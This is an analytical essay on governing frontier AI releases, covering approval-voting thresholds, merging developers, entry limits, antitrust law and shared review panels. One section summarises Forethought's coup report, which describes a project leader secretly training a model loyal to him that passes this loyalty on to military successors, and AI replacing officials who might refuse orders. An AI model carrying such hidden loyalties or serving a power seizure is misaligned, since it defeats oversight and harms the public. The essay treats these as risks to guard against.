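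Suppose each of n members judges a model correctly with probability p, whether the model is good or harmful. Requiring k + 1 approvals instead of k is then an improvement if

β > (p / (1 − p))^(2k − n)

The table applies this to five members who are each right 84% of the time, as in the first table. The last column assumes that one model in ten is harmful.

| Best rule for five members | β | Harm of a bad release, as a multiple of the benefit of a good one |
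|---|---|---|
| One approval | below 0.007 | below 0.06 |
| Two approvals | 0.007 to 0.19 | 0.06 to 1.7 |
| Three approvals | 0.19 to 5.3 | 1.7 to 48 |
| Four approvals | 5.3 to 149 | 48 to about 1,300 |
| Five approvals | 149 to about 4,200 | about 1,300 to 38,000 |
| No releases | above 4,200 | above 38,000 |

If someone thinks a harmful release is 100 times as bad as a good release is good, they should want four approvals out of five. Requiring all five makes sense only if the ratio is above about 1,300. Above 38,000, even five approvals are too little evidence to justify a release.

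Strict voting rules are less necessary when committee members are more accurate. If each member were right 95% of the time, a majority would remain the best rule until the harm from a harmful release was 171 times the benefit of a good one, instead of 48 times. Sah and Stiglitz show that if members approve harmful models more often than they reject good ones, and β is above 1, the committee should require more than a simple majority.

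When reviews are more expensive, the best committee is smaller and requires fewer approvals. Suppose half of all models are good, and a harmful release does as much harm as a good one does good. Replacing a single reviewer with a majority vote of three is then worthwhile if each review costs less than 4.6% of the value of a good release. Going from three reviewers to five is worthwhile only if each review costs less than 1.8% of that value.

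Reviewers' pay is trivial next to the value of a frontier model, so the main drawback of review is delay. If five reviewers examine a model one after another and stop at the first refusal, a harmful model goes through 1.2 reviews on average and a good one goes through 3.6. Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay can reduce a project's value because competitors may act first, as in a patent race. Having all five reviewers examine the model at the same time takes more work but less time. This is probably the better choice for AI, since developers under commercial pressure will resist a slow process more than an expensive one.

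### Merging the developers

A government can merge only the developers it has authority over. Of the five known to have matched Claude Fable 5 by early December 2026, four are American and one, Moonshot AI, is Chinese. If the four American developers merged, two decision-makers would remain. With independent errors, the chance of a harmful release at V = −1 would fall from 58% to 29%, compared with 16% for a single decision-maker.

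*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of very capable AI, examines such a merger. It argues that merging would probably reduce racing among Western developers, in line with the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on consolidation. The reduction might be small, because teams inside one project may still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. A merger would also end useful competition, in which companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

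The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead and give the merged project more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own developers. A project created to beat China might also be politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder to steal its weights. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep weights away from weaker groups than from China, which has the resources and motive to persist. Stopping the weaker groups would still limit the number of decision-makers, because any group that steals a model's weights can use the model without anyone's approval.

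The note concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It also argues that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

### A project that nobody outside can check

When several developers have similar abilities, one of them can discover that another's model is dangerous or that its managers are misusing it. If a single project is far ahead, outsiders may not have the expertise to notice either problem.

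Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group could use its control of AI to seize power once AI surpasses human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. People who seize power today need the obedience of soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one leader. The head of an AI project could also secretly train a model to serve him and have it pass that loyalty on to later models, including some that the army uses. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

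All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and it could still happen with several competing projects. But according to the report, the risk is significantly higher with a single project, partly because no outside group would be skilled enough to audit its models for secret loyalties. The report advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from more than one provider.

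Having more projects also adds risk, because each has leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose the leaders of each project have a 2% chance of trying. The chance of at least one attempt is 2% with one project and almost 10% with five. If an attempt succeeds half the time when there are no rivals to expose it, the single project carries a 1% risk of a successful coup. Five projects are safer only if scrutiny from rivals cuts the success rate of each attempt below about 10%. That seems achievable if outsiders can inspect every project, but much less so if all the projects keep their best models secret.

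Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends on how likely a catastrophic accident is without it. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a third but add two percentage points to the risk of a coup, and both outcomes are equally bad. The merger would then reduce the total risk only if the accident risk started above 6%. Forethought's authors say they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. A reader with a much higher estimate could accept most of their reasoning and still favour a merger.

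Power could become concentrated even without a merger. Training costs are rising, and a developer whose AI automates AI research could pull far ahead. Forethought cites an estimated 40% chance that, within four months of full automation, better software alone would produce as much progress as the previous three years. At that pace, a lead of a few months would equal years of progress at the earlier rate.

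One proposed safeguard would require the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Like open publication in Gan's model, this would make it harder for one developer to keep a decisive lead, but it would also give more developers the power to release a dangerous model.

A merged project could instead answer to several governments, so that no single president controlled it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, and in a separate note Forethought tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. The governments would first have to agree, and bargaining among several parties is difficult.

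### Rules that protect the leaders

Limiting entry is less drastic than merging companies. If the number of developers would otherwise grow from five to ten, a limit of five would keep the chance of a harmful release at 58% instead of letting it rise to 82%. The limit would not reduce the chance below 58%, and it would protect the five developers from new competitors.

Critics see the same motive behind the leading companies' calls to slow down. Doctorow (2026) argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* that because customers can easily switch chatbots, they leave when a rival releases a better model. Every company therefore has to keep paying for new models, and none can stop and earn a profit. The companies could agree to stop competing, but that would be illegal and would leave the market open to cheap Chinese models. Doctorow says warnings about superintelligence give the government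 a reason to permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models.

Doctorow points out that technology companies have colluded before, for example by secretly promising not to recruit each other's engineers. People with quite different interests share his suspicion. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow alongside other critics, including Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the same concern about smaller companies trying to catch up.

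The danger may be real even if the labs warning of it have a commercial motive. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that extra time would help the leading labs strategically, but allows that the call to slow down may be sincere. The accusation of self-interest bears more on who should write the rules than on whether rules are needed. Karpf (2026) draws that conclusion in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties.

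In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. A post archived by The Code, apparently written for Anthropic, replies that the company tries to design rules that favour smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The post also says that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models, not those catching up.

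A rule that slows only the leading developers would answer much of the objection that incumbents want regulation to protect them from rivals, since a company with that motive would be unlikely to ask for a rule that slowed only itself. But the rule would also let more developers reach the frontier. If a dangerous ability first appeared there, more of them could release it at about the same time. Safety researchers would have more time, but also more developers to worry about. To avoid this, the rule would have to apply to any developer that reaches a dangerous ability, whatever its size. Small companies could then compete freely until their models became dangerous.

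### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is an obstacle both to mergers between AI developers and to agreements to slow down. A merger of the leading developers would create a near-monopoly. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

Antitrust law may discourage more modest cooperation too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that labs could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter them. That would be a loss, because sharing evidence is one of the best remedies for the unilateralist's curse.

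Lawfare describes several ways to reduce the antitrust risk of working together on AI safety. Congress could create safe harbours for genuine safety work, or copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance that applies the rule of reason to good-faith safety research.

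An antitrust exemption for sharing test results would be easier to defend than one for a joint speed limit. Developers can exchange evidence about a dangerous ability and still compete on price, quality and release dates. A joint speed limit restricts competition directly, and officials would find it hard to tell a safety measure from a cartel. It would be safer for a public authority to set the limit after hearing from the developers, though they would lobby it.

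### Keeping the developers and sharing the approval

Governments could also keep the existing developers and require them all to get approval from the same body. Forethought suggests a central body that would have to approve the training of significantly more capable AI. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry standards body to test frontier models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) says this standards body and the White House's vetting plan could in effect slow frontier development without a formal pause.

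Suppose a panel of five reviewers, each as accurate as a developer, decides by majority vote. Its verdict on each new ability applies to every developer under its authority. Suppose also that all errors are independent. The table compares this arrangement with a merger.

| Arrangement | Harmful ability gets out | Beneficial ability gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, no panel | 58% | almost 100% |
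| One merged developer, no panel | 16% | 84% |
| One merged developer and a panel | 0.5% | 82% |
| Five developers and a panel | 2% | 97% |
| Four merged into one, a fifth separate, no panel | 29% | 97% |
| Four developers under a panel, a fifth outside it | 17% | over 99% |

Adding a panel reduces the risk far more than merging the developers does, and it keeps few beneficial models from the public. With a panel in place, a merger would reduce the risk only from 2% to 0.5%, while the share of beneficial abilities that reach the public would fall from 97% to 82%. Unless a harmful release would do much more harm than a beneficial one would do good, the merger would not be worthwhile, even ignoring the danger of concentrated power.

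The 2% figure is optimistic because real reviewers would share some errors with each other and with the developers. The panel should therefore include reviewers who use different methods and should not depend on the developers' own tests.

Developers should not sit on the panel. A company that could vote on a competitor's release would have a reason to refuse a safe one, so the panel's own rules would create the problem that the incumbency objection describes. The panel would be harder to capture if several institutions appointed its members, instead of a president appointing them all, because anyone who wanted to control it would need three of the five votes.

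The largest remaining risk in the table comes from the developer outside the panel's authority. With one such developer, the chance that a harmful ability gets out rises from 2% to 17%. Stricter voting by the panel would barely reduce this risk, since even requiring all five reviewers to agree would lower it only to 16%. The panel would do better to bring the developer under its authority, perhaps through an agreement with the developer's government. Fudenberg and Koh also mention proposals for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy rivals' data centres, which would give each state a veto over the others' projects but risk a wider conflict.
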